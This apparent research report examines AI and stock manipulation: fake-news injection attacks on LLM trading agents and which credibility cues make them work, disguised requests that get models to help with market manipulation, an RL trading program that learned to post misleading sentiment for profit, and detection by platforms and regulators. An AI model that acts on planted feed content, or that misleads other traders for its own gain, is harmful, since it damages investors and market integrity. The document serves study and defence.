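An extra fake post costs its sender a fraction of a cent and makes everyone else's posts less credible. Manipulators lose from this as well, but no single one has a reason to hold back. They will keep posting as long as each post earns more than it costs, which at current prices could continue until anonymous praise is nearly worthless.

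Scepticism towards anonymous praise doesn't protect everyone equally. Organisers can move to private groups, where victims believe they know the adviser, or pay influencers whose followers already trust them. Buyers who treat a pump as a lottery may use a flood of fake posts to choose which stock to bet on.

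## What happens when trading programs read and write the posts?

Manipulators can now fool programs as well as people. AI trading agents are LLM-based programs that read news and market data and place orders. In simulations, fabricated news often changes what these agents do, but nobody has measured how that would affect real prices. A trading program could also write misleading posts to help its own trades, although the only experiment on this so far produced weak evidence.

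### Who is reading

Programs were trading on the mood of social media before today's LLMs existed. A typical one labels each post positive, negative or neutral and buys or sells according to the balance. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes how easily a message can mislead programs that predict share prices from tweets. The researchers quoted an influencer's tweet with a word or two altered, and needed no access to an investor's program or data.

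In May 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system. Robinhood (2026) reports that by late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The company then announced agents inside its own app, which require no technical skill. Millions of customers will be able to use them and choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, as Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have introduced similar services.

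A Robinhood agent can spend only the money in its own account, and the customer must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Customers will also be able to buy extra data for their agents. One $8-a-month feed tracks "emerging narratives from social chatter", the kind of material astroturfers produce, across thousands of US stocks.

### Fabricated news against a test agent

Information injection means planting false content in the feeds that an agent treats as evidence. Wang and Saxena tested it with simulated trading in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, assuming a weak attacker who can only post in public.

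Wang and Saxena's main test agent was a short program built around GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. For each of 15 US stocks, the agent received prices, technical indicators and news, and answered with an order to buy, sell or hold. They recorded that answer, added one piece of misleading text and ran the agent again. They counted an attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. With no added text, the answer never changed in 150 repeat runs, so random variation doesn't explain the results. The study covers about 10,000 decisions.

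| Text added to the agent's news | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- |
| False report of a specific event | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| Claim that several sources agree | 62% |
| Selected facts presented as decisive | 53% |
| Vague claim about the market's mood | 51% |
| **All fabricated information** | **62%** |
| **Attempts to override the agent's instructions** | **14%** |

Attempts to override an LLM's instructions are a better-known attack than fake news. They try to make the agent abandon its task, whereas fake news looks like the evidence the task requires. One of the four kinds of override text targeted tools this agent didn't have, but excluding it raises the 14% only to 16%.

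Two false reports about senior executives changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. Wang and Saxena then took one of them, about a chief executive's arrest, and removed signs of credibility without changing the claim. Removing either the named source or the urgent tone reduced the report's success rate from 100% to 0%, and hedging the wording reduced it by less. The agent was responding to how the report looked, since it had no way to check whether it was true. These tests used only five runs per version on a single stock, so they show that such cues can decide the outcome but not how often they do. Blocking every item with a named source and an urgent tone would also block real breaking news.

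In a separate test, with posts that imitated real kinds of market event, false regulatory news changed 67% of the agent's decisions, while vague claims about a stock's momentum changed 26%. Only about half of the changes caused by the vague claims were in the intended direction. The slogans that promoters posted about CTRL Group would therefore probably have had little effect on an agent like this one, although human gamblers may buy because a crowd seems excited.

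Adding as many as 240 other headlines didn't protect the agent from the strongest fake reports, but those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim. Wang and Saxena didn't test what an agent does when a denial quickly follows the false report, as one did after the hacked Associated Press tweet.

### Larger models and teams of agents

Wang and Saxena repeated five attacks on larger models. The attacks changed 65% of decisions with GPT-4o-mini, 44% with GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o never acted on the invented indicators or the claimed agreement between sources, probably because both conflicted with market data it already had. It had nothing to check false reports about an executive against, and those succeeded 93% of the time.

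GPT-5 had different weaknesses. False reports about executives never changed its decision on the two stocks it had planned not to trade, but often changed it on the other three. The invented indicators that had failed against GPT-4o worked on GPT-5 60% of the time.

Most of these tests labelled the fake item as adversarial, which gave the models a warning that a real feed wouldn't. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decisions when the fake had a label, but it changed 46% of them when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline. Without labels, four models from three companies changed between 46% and 72% of their decisions. Those tests used only the 12 fakes that had worked best on the original agent, so they overstate how often an average fake would succeed.

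Some developers divide a trading decision among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements with a single agent:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- |
| Single agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report to an aggregator, which advises the trader | 9% |

The debate didn't help because the analysts had all read the same fake item and reinforced each other's conclusions. The trader saw three analysts agree, although they had only one source. Astroturfing misleads human readers in a similar way.

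In the hierarchy, the aggregator compared the claim with the other analysts' reports and passed on a more cautious summary. The fake story still appeared in the analysts' reports in every run, but the trader usually didn't act on it. Wang and Saxena checked whether the hierarchy did well only because it seldom traded. On real news, the hierarchy made the same decision as the single agent for all eight stocks in this test. Only one of those decisions was a trade, so the check could have missed a small difference. Extra agents also take time, which matters to someone trading on breaking news.

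An owner's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In a smaller test, fake events changed 70% of the agent's decisions in aggressive mode and 28% in conservative mode.

### What a changed decision costs

Fake posts can change which way an agent trades, but whether it loses money depends on how prices then move. Wang and Saxena ran the agent through two months of historical prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowed money. A single fake post made little difference. Repeated false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average than it would have been without the attack, largely because one stock, Micron, rose strongly. Repeated false bad news left it $309 worse off.

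The study used historical prices, which the agent's orders couldn't change, so it doesn't measure how far a fake post would move a real market. It also included only large and medium-sized companies, while promoters prefer thinly traded ones. An agent could be easier to fool about a microcap because it would find less information to check a false claim against, but its owner might never let it trade such a stock.

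The main test agent used GPT-4o-mini, a model that is now more than two years old. Wang and Saxena argue that small investors will choose cheap, fast models, and Robinhood's decision to offer OpenAI's low-cost GPT-Luna free until the end of the year supports that view. But Luna is much newer than GPT-4o-mini, and the differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5 show that a newer model may be fooled by different fakes.

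### Why other studies report different rates

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that makes small changes to real news, such as a different figure or cause, and learns which kinds of change work. They tested it on an agent trading bitcoin over 60 days in spring 2023. Fakes made up 69% of the items the agent retrieved, but its decision changed on only 16 days, a success rate of 27% compared with Wang and Saxena's 62%. A slightly altered figure gives an agent less reason to change its decision than news of an arrest does, which probably explains much of the gap.

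The attacker in that study was in other ways more powerful than Wang and Saxena's. It planted fakes every day and could alter the agent's instructions, for example to make its judgments overconfident, which nobody can do just by posting. Giving the agent a summary of past price patterns reduced the number of days with changed decisions from 16 to 11.

The attack lowered the agent's return only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three other methods of writing fake posts changed fewer decisions, but the agent's return rose to between 40% and 53%. The number of changed decisions is therefore a poor measure of how much an attack costs its victim.

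Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, directly measured the money a trading system lost to manipulated headlines. The system combined a price forecast with an LLM's reading of headlines. The attacker altered headlines on one day of a 14-month simulation in ways human readers can't see. Some changes made the company's name unrecognisable to the program, and others added hidden text that reversed the tone. FinBERT, a language model for finance, misread 99% of headlines with the first kind of change and 67% with the second.

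That one day reduced the system's returns by about 3% on average, and by as much as 17.7 percentage points a year. A single day can matter because a wrong trade may leave the system holding the wrong position for some time. The system still made a profit, so its owner might not notice the problem. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, adds that studies at this stage generally don't record which inputs each decision used, so an auditor couldn't trace a bad trade to a fake headline. But the attacker would have to alter a headline before it reached the program, as a dishonest editor could, and most manipulators don't have that access.

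Of these studies, *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to astroturfing, because its attacker supplies a share of all the social-media posts that the agents read. It simulates trading in Apple shares during November 2021, with fakes making up 15% to 75% of those posts. A random mix of positive and negative fakes did little harm. Consistently negative fakes reduced the agents' return for the month by 0.6 percentage points when they made up 15% of posts and by 4.4 points at 75%. Apple's shares rose that month, so the fakes kept the agents out of a profitable trade.

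The arrangement of the agents affected losses here too. A single agent lost more than five points even when only 15% of the posts were fake. Two designs that made agents weigh conflicting evidence before deciding never lost more than 1.3 points. The general pattern held when Sua and colleagues switched to a different LLM, but they tested only one stock over one month.

They also assumed that the fakes would get into the agents' feed. Supplying 15% of the posts an agent reads about Apple could take a huge campaign, because so many people discuss the company. For a company that hardly anyone mentions, a few dozen accounts might supply nearly all the posts.

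### A program that writes its own posts

A trading program might also learn to mislead other traders without being told to. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that raise a numerical reward, in this case the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.

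About every 30 seconds, the program chose two numbers. One set how many shares to buy or sell. The other set the tone of a social-media post, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and a small LLM wrote the post in that tone. The program had no information about what either number meant. It could only learn which choices tended to come before higher profits.

The simulated market replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight heavily traded stocks and one fund over five days. A second program acted as the victim. Roughly once a minute, it sampled recent posts, judged whether they were mostly positive, negative or neutral, and traded on the assumption that the price would follow. Byrd compared results when the first program could post and when it could only trade:

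| Average result per simulated day | Without posts | With posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning program | $533 profit | $803 profit |
| Victim | $17 loss | $20 loss |

The learning program's average profit rose by 50%, and it improved on seven of the nine symbols. Byrd concludes that the program learned to influence the victim for its own benefit.

The $270 gain could easily be chance. The standard deviation across trials was nearly $1,900 under each condition. With 180 trials per condition, the standard error of the difference is about $197, so the gain is about 1.4 standard errors. If the posts had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about one time in six. Seven or more improvements out of nine would happen about 9% of the time if each were a coin toss.

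This calculation treats the trials as independent, but groups of them replayed the same stock on the same day. Comparing each stock-day with and without posts might give a clearer answer in either direction, but the published tables give only totals for each symbol.

The victim's losses also raise doubt, because they grew by less than $3, about 1% of what the learning program gained. The rest of the gain must have come from trading against the replayed orders or from luck. A misled victim can move the price and so help the program trade on better terms with everyone else. But the people who placed the replayed orders had done so long before and couldn't react to the simulated prices, so the program may have profited more easily than it would in a real market.

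Byrd also measured the effect on the same hour of data that the program had trained on. In an earlier test without the victim, the program made an average of only about $20 on the half-hour that followed its training, compared with more than $500 on the training data. Byrd also did not compare the program's posts with posts in a random tone, which would help to show whether the program had learned to manipulate the victim or had only confused it.

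The victim program also never learned to discount the posts, as a person or a better program might. It responded only to their tone, so their content hardly mattered. One post, for example, accused other traders of running a pump-and-dump and falsely claimed that 10,000 shares had been sold.

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment. Sua and colleagues cite it and list an attacker that learns this way as future work.

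The general idea is still plausible, because training a program only for profit gives it no reason to avoid profitable manipulation. Byrd had previously found that a trading program could discover spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, when other traders were watching the order book. If something similar happened in a real market, a court might have to decide who was responsible for a deception nobody had requested.

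Unlike Byrd's program, LLM-based agents can understand what a misleading post is. That understanding might lead an agent to refuse to write one, or it might help the agent mislead people more effectively.

### Could many agents trade the same way at once?

Wang and Saxena argue that the greater danger is many agents responding together. Human traders disagree about the news, so when some want to buy, others are willing to sell. AI agents may read the same feeds using a few similar models, so one false post could make a large share of them trade in the same direction within seconds. Traders call this herding. A manipulator who already owned the stock could then sell to the agents without spending weeks coaching victims in a chat group.

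Even small orders could move the price of a thinly traded stock. If the agents of 1% of the 150,000 Robinhood customers with agent accounts each bought $500 of shares in response to the same post, they would spend $750,000 in total. That is almost nine times the value of CTRL Group shares that traded on an ordinary day before the alleged pump. The same purchases would barely affect Apple's share price, because billions of dollars of its stock trade every day.

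But the study of 10,000 decisions didn't measure herding, because each simulated agent traded alone. Its strongest support for the idea is that the same fakes worked on models from three companies. Even the most susceptible model, tested with fakes chosen for their strength, kept its original decision in 28% of trials.

Some other results suggest agents would react less uniformly than Wang and Saxena expect. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold a stock, but only 12% when it had been about to buy. Real customers own different shares, choose different strategies and allow different amounts of risk, so agents would be in many different states when they read the same post. Agents also check the news at different times, and some orders have to wait for the customer's approval. Other traders might sell to the agents as soon as the price jumped.

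The danger would be greater if most customers turned off approval and used the same default model and data feed. It would also be greater if there were fewer active traders to correct a false price. Robinhood plans to offer weekend trading in US shares, subject to regulatory review, starting with a selected list of stocks and funds. The list may exclude the obscure companies that are easiest to manipulate.

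## What can platforms and AI companies detect?

Platforms can catch campaigns whose accounts post the same words, share the same link or post at the same moment. They can also catch campaigns in which an LLM rewords every post, if the accounts post often enough. Campaigns are much harder to catch when they post rarely, use private chats or pay real people to post. AI companies can see what customers ask their models to write, but not what people do with a model they have downloaded.

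Detection programs look at the text of posts, the accounts that publish them, coordination among those accounts, and any link to a price move. Generative AI weakens some of these signals much more than others.

### The text

A program that detects AI-written text usually learns from examples of human and machine writing, then scores each new post. Short posts provide little evidence, and the best available detectors failed on the fox8 network.

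Such programs can do well when their training examples closely match the posts they need to detect. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) had an LLM imitate 100 real Telegram channels that covered the wars in the Middle East, then trained a simple program to tell the imitations from the real posts using only short sequences of characters. Given one LLM post and one real post from the same channels, the program scored the LLM's post as more machine-like 96% of the time. But it had learned from labelled posts by the same LLM, and a platform rarely knows which LLM a manipulator uses.

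Even a perfect detector of AI writing couldn't tell campaign posts from honest ones, because honest people use LLMs too. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells detection software, scanned 43 million social media posts and flagged more than 18% of them as AI, including 42% of the LinkedIn posts it scanned. These figures come from GPTZero's own detector, whose errors could make them too high or too low. If the overall figure is roughly right and 1% of posts belong to campaigns, at most about one in 18 AI-written posts comes from a campaign.

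Careless operators still leave clues in their posts. Fox8's operator accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals, and *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked instructions and repeated wording to work out how an AI-driven influence campaign produced its texts. These clues are strong evidence when they appear, but an operator can remove them by searching the text before posting it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

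Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, and 1% of them belong to campaigns. A detector catches 95% of the campaign posts and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones (its false-positive rate). It flags 9,500 campaign posts and 19,800 innocent ones, so about 32% of its flags are right. Halving the false-positive rate would raise that to 49%. Innocent posts are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the campaigns do.

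A platform can do much better by judging accounts instead of single posts. Suppose each account writes 20 posts, so 500 accounts belong to campaigns and 49,500 don't. If the platform flags only accounts with at least five posts flagged by the detector, it will catch practically all the campaign accounts. About one in 26,000 innocent accounts gets at least five flags by chance, so the platform wrongly flags only about two.

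That calculation assumes the detector's mistakes are random, but they often aren't. Someone who writes in a second language and polishes every post with an LLM, or a fan who repeats a forum's slogans, may trigger the detector each time. The table keeps the overall false-positive rate at 2% but changes who receives the false flags.

| Where the false flags fall | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that belong to campaigns |
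| --- | --- | --- |
| At random across all innocent accounts | About 2 | 99.6% |
| Half at random, half on accounts whose every post triggers the detector | 495 | 50% |
| All on accounts whose every post triggers the detector | 990 | 34% |

In the last case, grouping achieves almost nothing, because 20 flags on one account are really the same mistake 20 times.

A manipulator can also publish fewer campaign posts from each account. If 10,000 accounts each publish one campaign post among 19 ordinary ones, the five-flag rule catches only about five of the accounts. The platform then has to look for patterns across accounts, such as a burst of suspicious posts about one small stock on one afternoon.

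Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in Transformation* that a campaign was detectable even with unreliable classifiers, as long as it released a large amount of artificial content at once.

Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, planted GPT-written messages in real streams of posts and compared several programs for finding them. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers can train to classify text, performed best. Grouping the results by time, user and topic then revealed clear patterns from the small planted campaigns.

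The same method, used on posts from the 2024 US presidential election, pointed to growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. This result is harder to check because nobody has a list of which election posts were machine-written. Some of the growth could come from honest users who had started using LLMs. If supporters of one candidate, or owners of one stock, all polish their posts with the same chatbot on the day of big news, their posts will resemble a coordinated campaign in timing, topic and wording.

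### The account

Account-based detectors check how old an account is, how often it posts, whom it follows and how varied its interests are. Platforms also see phone numbers, IP addresses and devices, which outside researchers don't.

An AI-generated profile picture can also be a clue. Ruhr University Bochum's *How Common Are Fake Profile Pictures on Twitter?* (2024) reports that 0.052% of almost 15 million Twitter accounts examined, or roughly 7,800, used an AI-generated picture of a person. Because such pictures are rare, accounts that use them might be worth a closer look, but this check would miss accounts with stolen photographs, like fox8's.

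Generative AI mainly makes it easier to give each account a distinct character. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* describes campaigns from before this change. It found remarkably similar patterns on several continents and attributes them to the motives of the people who carry out the campaigns. Hired astroturfers don't believe in the cause, so many put little effort into creating distinctive personas or varying their behavior between accounts.

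The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, contrasts low-effort and elaborate campaigns. During the Syrian civil war, networks of accounts repeatedly posted identical messages and hardly tried to hide it. Operations linked to the Russian government instead imitated Black Lives Matter activists on several platforms for long periods. The accounts that promoted CTRL Group fit the low-effort type. An LLM can write for its five-hundredth persona as consistently as for its first, so a small operator could now run something closer to an elaborate campaign.

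But an LLM doesn't supply a new phone number, device or internet connection for each persona. These traces matter more as the text improves, and they give platforms an advantage over others trying to detect campaigns.

### Coordination among accounts

A campaign has to push the same asset at roughly the same time, however well each persona behaves. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how much of that coordination remains visible when an LLM writes the posts. They took 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels and added fake channels whose membership they knew exactly. Each fake channel copied the style of a real one and had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed an invented story. They did not post any of the fake messages on Telegram.

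The table shows how well five detectors separated fake channels from real ones. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake channel above a random real one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector looks for | Score in easier conditions | Score in harder conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 when channels copy the post | 0.36 to 0.53 when an LLM rewords it |
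| The same link within an hour | 1.00 when posts share a link | About 0.50 when they don't |
| Posts in the same two-minute periods | 0.95 to 0.97 when channels post within five minutes | 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
| Similar words | 0.86 to 0.93 for reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.74 to 0.80 for vague claims |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94 at one a day |

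Older detectors look for shortcuts that human operators took to save work, and LLMs make those shortcuts unnecessary. Comparing the meaning of posts remains much more effective. This method found campaigns even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

The detector scored 0.87 to 0.94 on quiet campaigns, but most of the channels it flagged would be real because real channels far outnumber fake ones. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. With ten fake channels and about 195 real ones, that is eight correct flags and about 32 wrong ones.

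The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence, but none of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same sources resemble each other, so the detector misclassifies them as a campaign. In finance, the same error would likely affect forums with distinctive slang, like r/wallstreetbets, and accounts that repeat company press releases.

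Stock promotion may be easier to detect than the political channels covered by the experiment. A political campaign can repeat a mild claim for years, but a pump needs many buyers within days or hours, which makes it hard to limit posting to once a day. A ramp-and-dump avoids this problem by doing its most intensive persuasion in private chats.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns in a simulated Telegram where an LLM wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. Every detector failed. Even the one that compared meanings scored only about 0.6, and it had to flag more than half of the ordinary channels to catch 80% of the fake ones. The simulated channels all reacted to the same news in the same LLM's style, and by that detector's measure they were about 40 times more alike than real channels. The fake channels in this test also published more cover posts, which made them harder to find.

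Real platforms aren't that uniform, because people use different LLMs and many use none. But if more honest users let LLMs write for them, campaigns will be harder to detect. Detection is also difficult because, in a pump, the accounts most likely to resemble the promoters' belong to people the promoters have fooled. In the simulation, some ordinary channels repeated the campaign's story in their own words, and several of them were among the detector's false positives.

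### The link to a price

Some detectors combine posts with market data, on the assumption that manipulation should show up in both. This could reduce false alarms, since most similar-sounding posts don't come before a price surge. The published tests include very few confirmed cases.

Neela's detector, which flagged GameStop with the help of synthetic Reddit data, gives each stock a daily score between 0 and 1. Four-fifths of the score comes from social media signals and one-fifth from unusual trading, measured with real data. The detector's three positive cases, GameStop, AMC and BlackBerry, all date from 2021, and the other 30 labelled days were ordinary.

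At its default threshold of 0.5, the detector raised no alerts and missed all three. At 0.2, it caught all three without a false alarm, but Neela had designed the weights with GameStop in mind and calls the perfect result "suspiciously good". A much simpler rule that used only price and volume was better at picking out GameStop's peak days, scoring 0.86 against the detector's 0.65 on the ranking measure used above.

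Neela's main argument for including social media is that it gives earlier warning than the simple rule, which reacts only once the price is moving. But the evidence for the 22-day warning is inconsistent. One passage reports scores above 0.55 on several days in January 2021, and another gives 0.45 as that month's highest score.

*Hide-and-Shill* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied crypto with far more data. It used 100,000 real Twitter posts from 2020 to 2024 that contained hype words, 600,000 comments, and 50,000 synthetic episodes written by LLMs. Its detector trained against a simulated promoter that kept changing its tactics, and received a larger reward for a correct label when the token's price then moved a lot. In tests, 90% of the posts it flagged were manipulative, and it caught 91% of the manipulative posts.

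Shi and colleagues took their labels from lists of Telegram pump groups, unusual surges in price and volume, and expert review of 10,000 cases, rather than from court findings. The test is partly circular, because price surges helped determine the labels and the detector also received price data. An honest post that happened to come before a surge could easily be mislabelled as manipulation.

The test also had an unusually high share of manipulation. About 8.7% of the real discussion threads were labeled manipulative, after a search for hype words had removed most ordinary talk. If the test posts had the same mix, the detector's false-positive rate works out to about 1%. At that rate, about half of its flags would be wrong in a feed where only 1% of posts were manipulative.

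In another test, the LLM DeepSeek wrote 1,000 promotional posts that avoided the usual hype words. The detector caught 892 of them, and the best alternative caught 689. This is encouraging, but the training data included posts by the same LLM, so the detector may have learned to recognize DeepSeek's writing style as well as signs of manipulation.

Better tests need data that is hard to get outside the companies. Neela needed the public archive of Reddit data, which closed in 2023, and a researcher writing in Stuff (2026) says researchers have lost the access to platform data they need to monitor this kind of manipulation. Platforms don't have their users' trading records, and the brokers and market regulators who do have them lack the private account data behind the posts.

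### Private groups and paid people

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. Its owner, Meta, therefore can't check whether a group's "adviser" is giving the same instructions as fifty other advisers. It can still see how an account behaves, for example whether a new number suddenly creates many groups, and it can act on users' reports. In August 2025, Meta said it had banned 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of the year.

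Ordinary group chats on Telegram and Discord don't have this kind of encryption, so the companies could search them for pump announcements. Their detection is limited mostly by policy and effort. Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe Telegram as moderating little.

A program that looks for bots should also miss paid promoters, because an influencer who takes money to praise a token has a genuine account, a real history and followers who chose to be there. The payment usually happens off the platform, and hardly any of the crypto influencers on the leaked price list disclosed being paid. A platform might notice thirty influencers praising the same token within an hour, but real news can prompt the same burst of posts.

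### When the scammer is a customer

A platform can see the advertising in a ramp-and-dump more clearly than any other part. The alleged Ostin and China Liberal Education schemes both used advertisements on Meta's platforms to find victims, and Meta reviews and charges for every advertisement.

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents projecting that about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. One document estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more, and charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices.

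Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view of its work. It said that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Investment fraud is also only part of the $16 billion, and price manipulation is a smaller part.

The 95% rule has some justification. In the example of a million posts, a platform that acted on every flag would punish two innocent people for each guilty one, and a small business that loses its advertising account can lose most of its customers. But a platform that is only 80% sure of fraud could still pause the advertisement and ask for proof of identity. Charging suspected advertisers more makes fraud less profitable, but the platform then earns money from the advertisements it suspects most.

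With ordinary posts, the incentives are weaker but similar. Fake accounts make a platform look busier, though they also annoy real users and advertisers.

### What the platforms have done

The main platforms have all acted against bots or fake content, but few of their measures would stop a careful stock promoter.

| Platform | Measure | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | Asks automated accounts to label themselves; began showing the country where an account is based in November 2025 | Operators who leave off the label or disguise their location |
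| Meta | Began labelling realistic AI images, video and audio in 2024 | Ordinary text posts |
| Reddit | Announced in May 2025, after the Zurich experiment, that outside services would help check that users are human | People who paste in text from an LLM |
| Telegram | Said in September 2024 that it would give rule-breakers' phone numbers and internet addresses to authorities with valid legal requests | Anyone the authorities haven't yet noticed |
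| Discord | Labels official bots and bans software that runs ordinary user accounts | Human promoters, like those in the Atlas Trading case |

The labels depend on honesty, and the people running the accounts that most need one are the least likely to ask for it. Identity checks are more useful because they make each additional persona harder to set up. But they can't show that a person is sincere, and a manipulator can rent verified accounts from real people, much as ramp-and-dump organisers use other people's brokerage accounts.

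Platforms often publish how many accounts they have removed. Meta said it took action against about a billion fake Facebook accounts in the first three months of 2025, and in October of that year X's head of product announced the removal of 1.7 million reply-spam bots. A higher number can mean better detection or more fake accounts. Meta's estimate of how many fake accounts remain is more informative. It put them at about 3% of Facebook's monthly users, which would be roughly 90 million accounts.

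### What AI companies can see

Unlike a social media platform, an AI company can see the request that produced a message. Where the platform sees a friendly message about a small company, the AI company may see the instruction to pose as an investment adviser and steer the reader towards the small company's shares. But the AI company doesn't see where the message goes or who trades afterwards, so the two kinds of evidence work best together. In 2025, WhatsApp and OpenAI jointly disrupted a Cambodian scam centre that had used ChatGPT to write the opening messages that led people into chats.

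Many requests look innocent, though. Companies legitimately ask for twenty versions of an enthusiastic post, and the scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed mostly used ChatGPT to translate and polish messages. An AI company that looks for manipulators among its ordinary customers has the same base-rate problem as a platform.

An LLM can also refuse to help with market manipulation. *FINSAFETYBENCH* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,881 requests in English and Chinese, covering eleven kinds of financial crime, including market manipulation, and three kinds of ethical violation. Most of the requests came from court judgments and practice questions for a professional finance exam. The five general-purpose models refused nearly all of the requests when they were worded directly. A sixth model, specialised in finance, refused less often.

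When Hou and colleagues used programs to disguise or reframe the same requests, the models often failed to refuse, although some resisted much better than others. Adding safety reminders to a model's instructions gave only limited protection against the more sophisticated disguises. The paper reports that models were weaker in Chinese, but its detailed results are mixed, with three models weaker in Chinese and three in English.

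The good results for direct requests are partly due to how Hou and colleagues built the test. They kept a request only if one model, which was also among the six they tested, consistently refused it. This excluded requests that sounded harmless enough to get an answer. Most of the LLMs in Squire's furniture experiment played the fraudulent seller without any disguise, and each message from a persona that chats about shares for weeks may look just as harmless.

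All six models can be downloaded and the largest has 32 billion parameters, so the results are relevant to what a manipulator can run privately but don't show how the strongest commercial models would behave. Whoever runs a downloaded model writes its instructions, can leave out the safety reminders, and can train it further on their own examples. For their research, Shi and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model on manipulative posts so that it could play the promoter.

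A downloaded model also has no customer account for anyone to ban. Antonakaki and Ioannidis generated all their test campaigns with Qwen2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model, on a single data-centre graphics processor, so no AI company could have seen the requests. Bans and monitoring therefore work best against people who use commercial models because they are convenient or better, and push more determined people towards models that no company monitors. The posts still have to appear on a platform, which can detect them from account and timing patterns.

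## What can regulators detect and punish?

A manipulator can hide who wrote a post but has to trade to profit from it. Brokers and exchanges record those trades, so regulators can find a scheme even when its posts look human. This works fairly well when the accounts are at American brokers, but much worse when orders come through a foreign broker and the proceeds leave the country within days. The law can already punish someone who uses AI to write lies about a stock, but it isn't clear who is liable when a program starts manipulating on its own.

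### From an odd price to a set of accounts

Many investigations begin with an unexplained price move. Exchanges watch for sudden jumps in price and volume, and can ask the company whether it has news. Fox Business' *SEC chairman warns of China-linked ramp-and-dump activity* reports that one company on the New York Stock Exchange told regulators it knew of nothing to explain the rise in its share price. Regulators halted the stock and the exchange began to investigate.

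Investigators then look for accounts that bought before the rise and sold during it. Timing is a better guide than the size of the sales, since the ten accounts in the CTRL Group case made only about 1% of the trades during the surge. The stock usually traded 17,000 shares a day, or only 1.7 million in a hundred trading days, so few accounts could have bought a lot of it in the quiet months and sold it in June.

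Investigators then look for links among those accounts, such as the shared computers and similar opening dates in the CTRL Group case. They need several links, because a single one could have an innocent explanation.

Investigators can examine the promotion last. WhatsApp's encryption stops Meta from reading a chat, but any member can give the whole conversation to investigators, who can compare the times of the instructions with the times of the trades. Organisers sometimes create more evidence by making victims send screenshots as proof, according to a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026).

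Trading records can be detailed enough to support a manipulation case without evidence from social-media posts. In April 2026, the SEC (2026) sued Harsh Patel, a day trader in Puerto Rico, alleging more than a thousand manipulations in over 400 securities. On May 13, 2021, he allegedly placed 22 orders for 31,800 shares of AeroCentury in 11 minutes, which helped raise the price from $7.49 to $8.50. He also placed buy orders at lower prices, allegedly to create the appearance of demand. He then sold all his shares within ten seconds, cancelled the remaining orders and made $19,456.

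The same case shows how slowly enforcement can move. In a recorded call in May 2021, one broker explained to Patel how his trading was manipulating prices, and it later closed his account. He allegedly moved about $3 million to two other brokers, and when they restricted him too, he traded through accounts in the names of a friend and an estranged relative. The SEC sued almost five years after the first broker's warning and says he had made more than $5 million by January 2024.

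### Where the records stop

The SEC ordered exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail after the flash crash of May 2010, when regulators needed months to reconstruct a few minutes of trading. The database collects every order, change, cancellation and trade in US stocks and options. It also gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person across several brokers. FINRA and the exchanges search this kind of data for suspicious patterns and refer cases to the SEC.

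The codes work only if the customer's details are genuine. The codes could connect accounts that Patel held in his own name at three brokers, but his relative's accounts would carry the relative's code. In February 2025, the SEC also let brokers stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of customers with a Social Security or taxpayer number. Regulators now have to ask the broker for a name, but the change protects millions of customers if someone steals the database.

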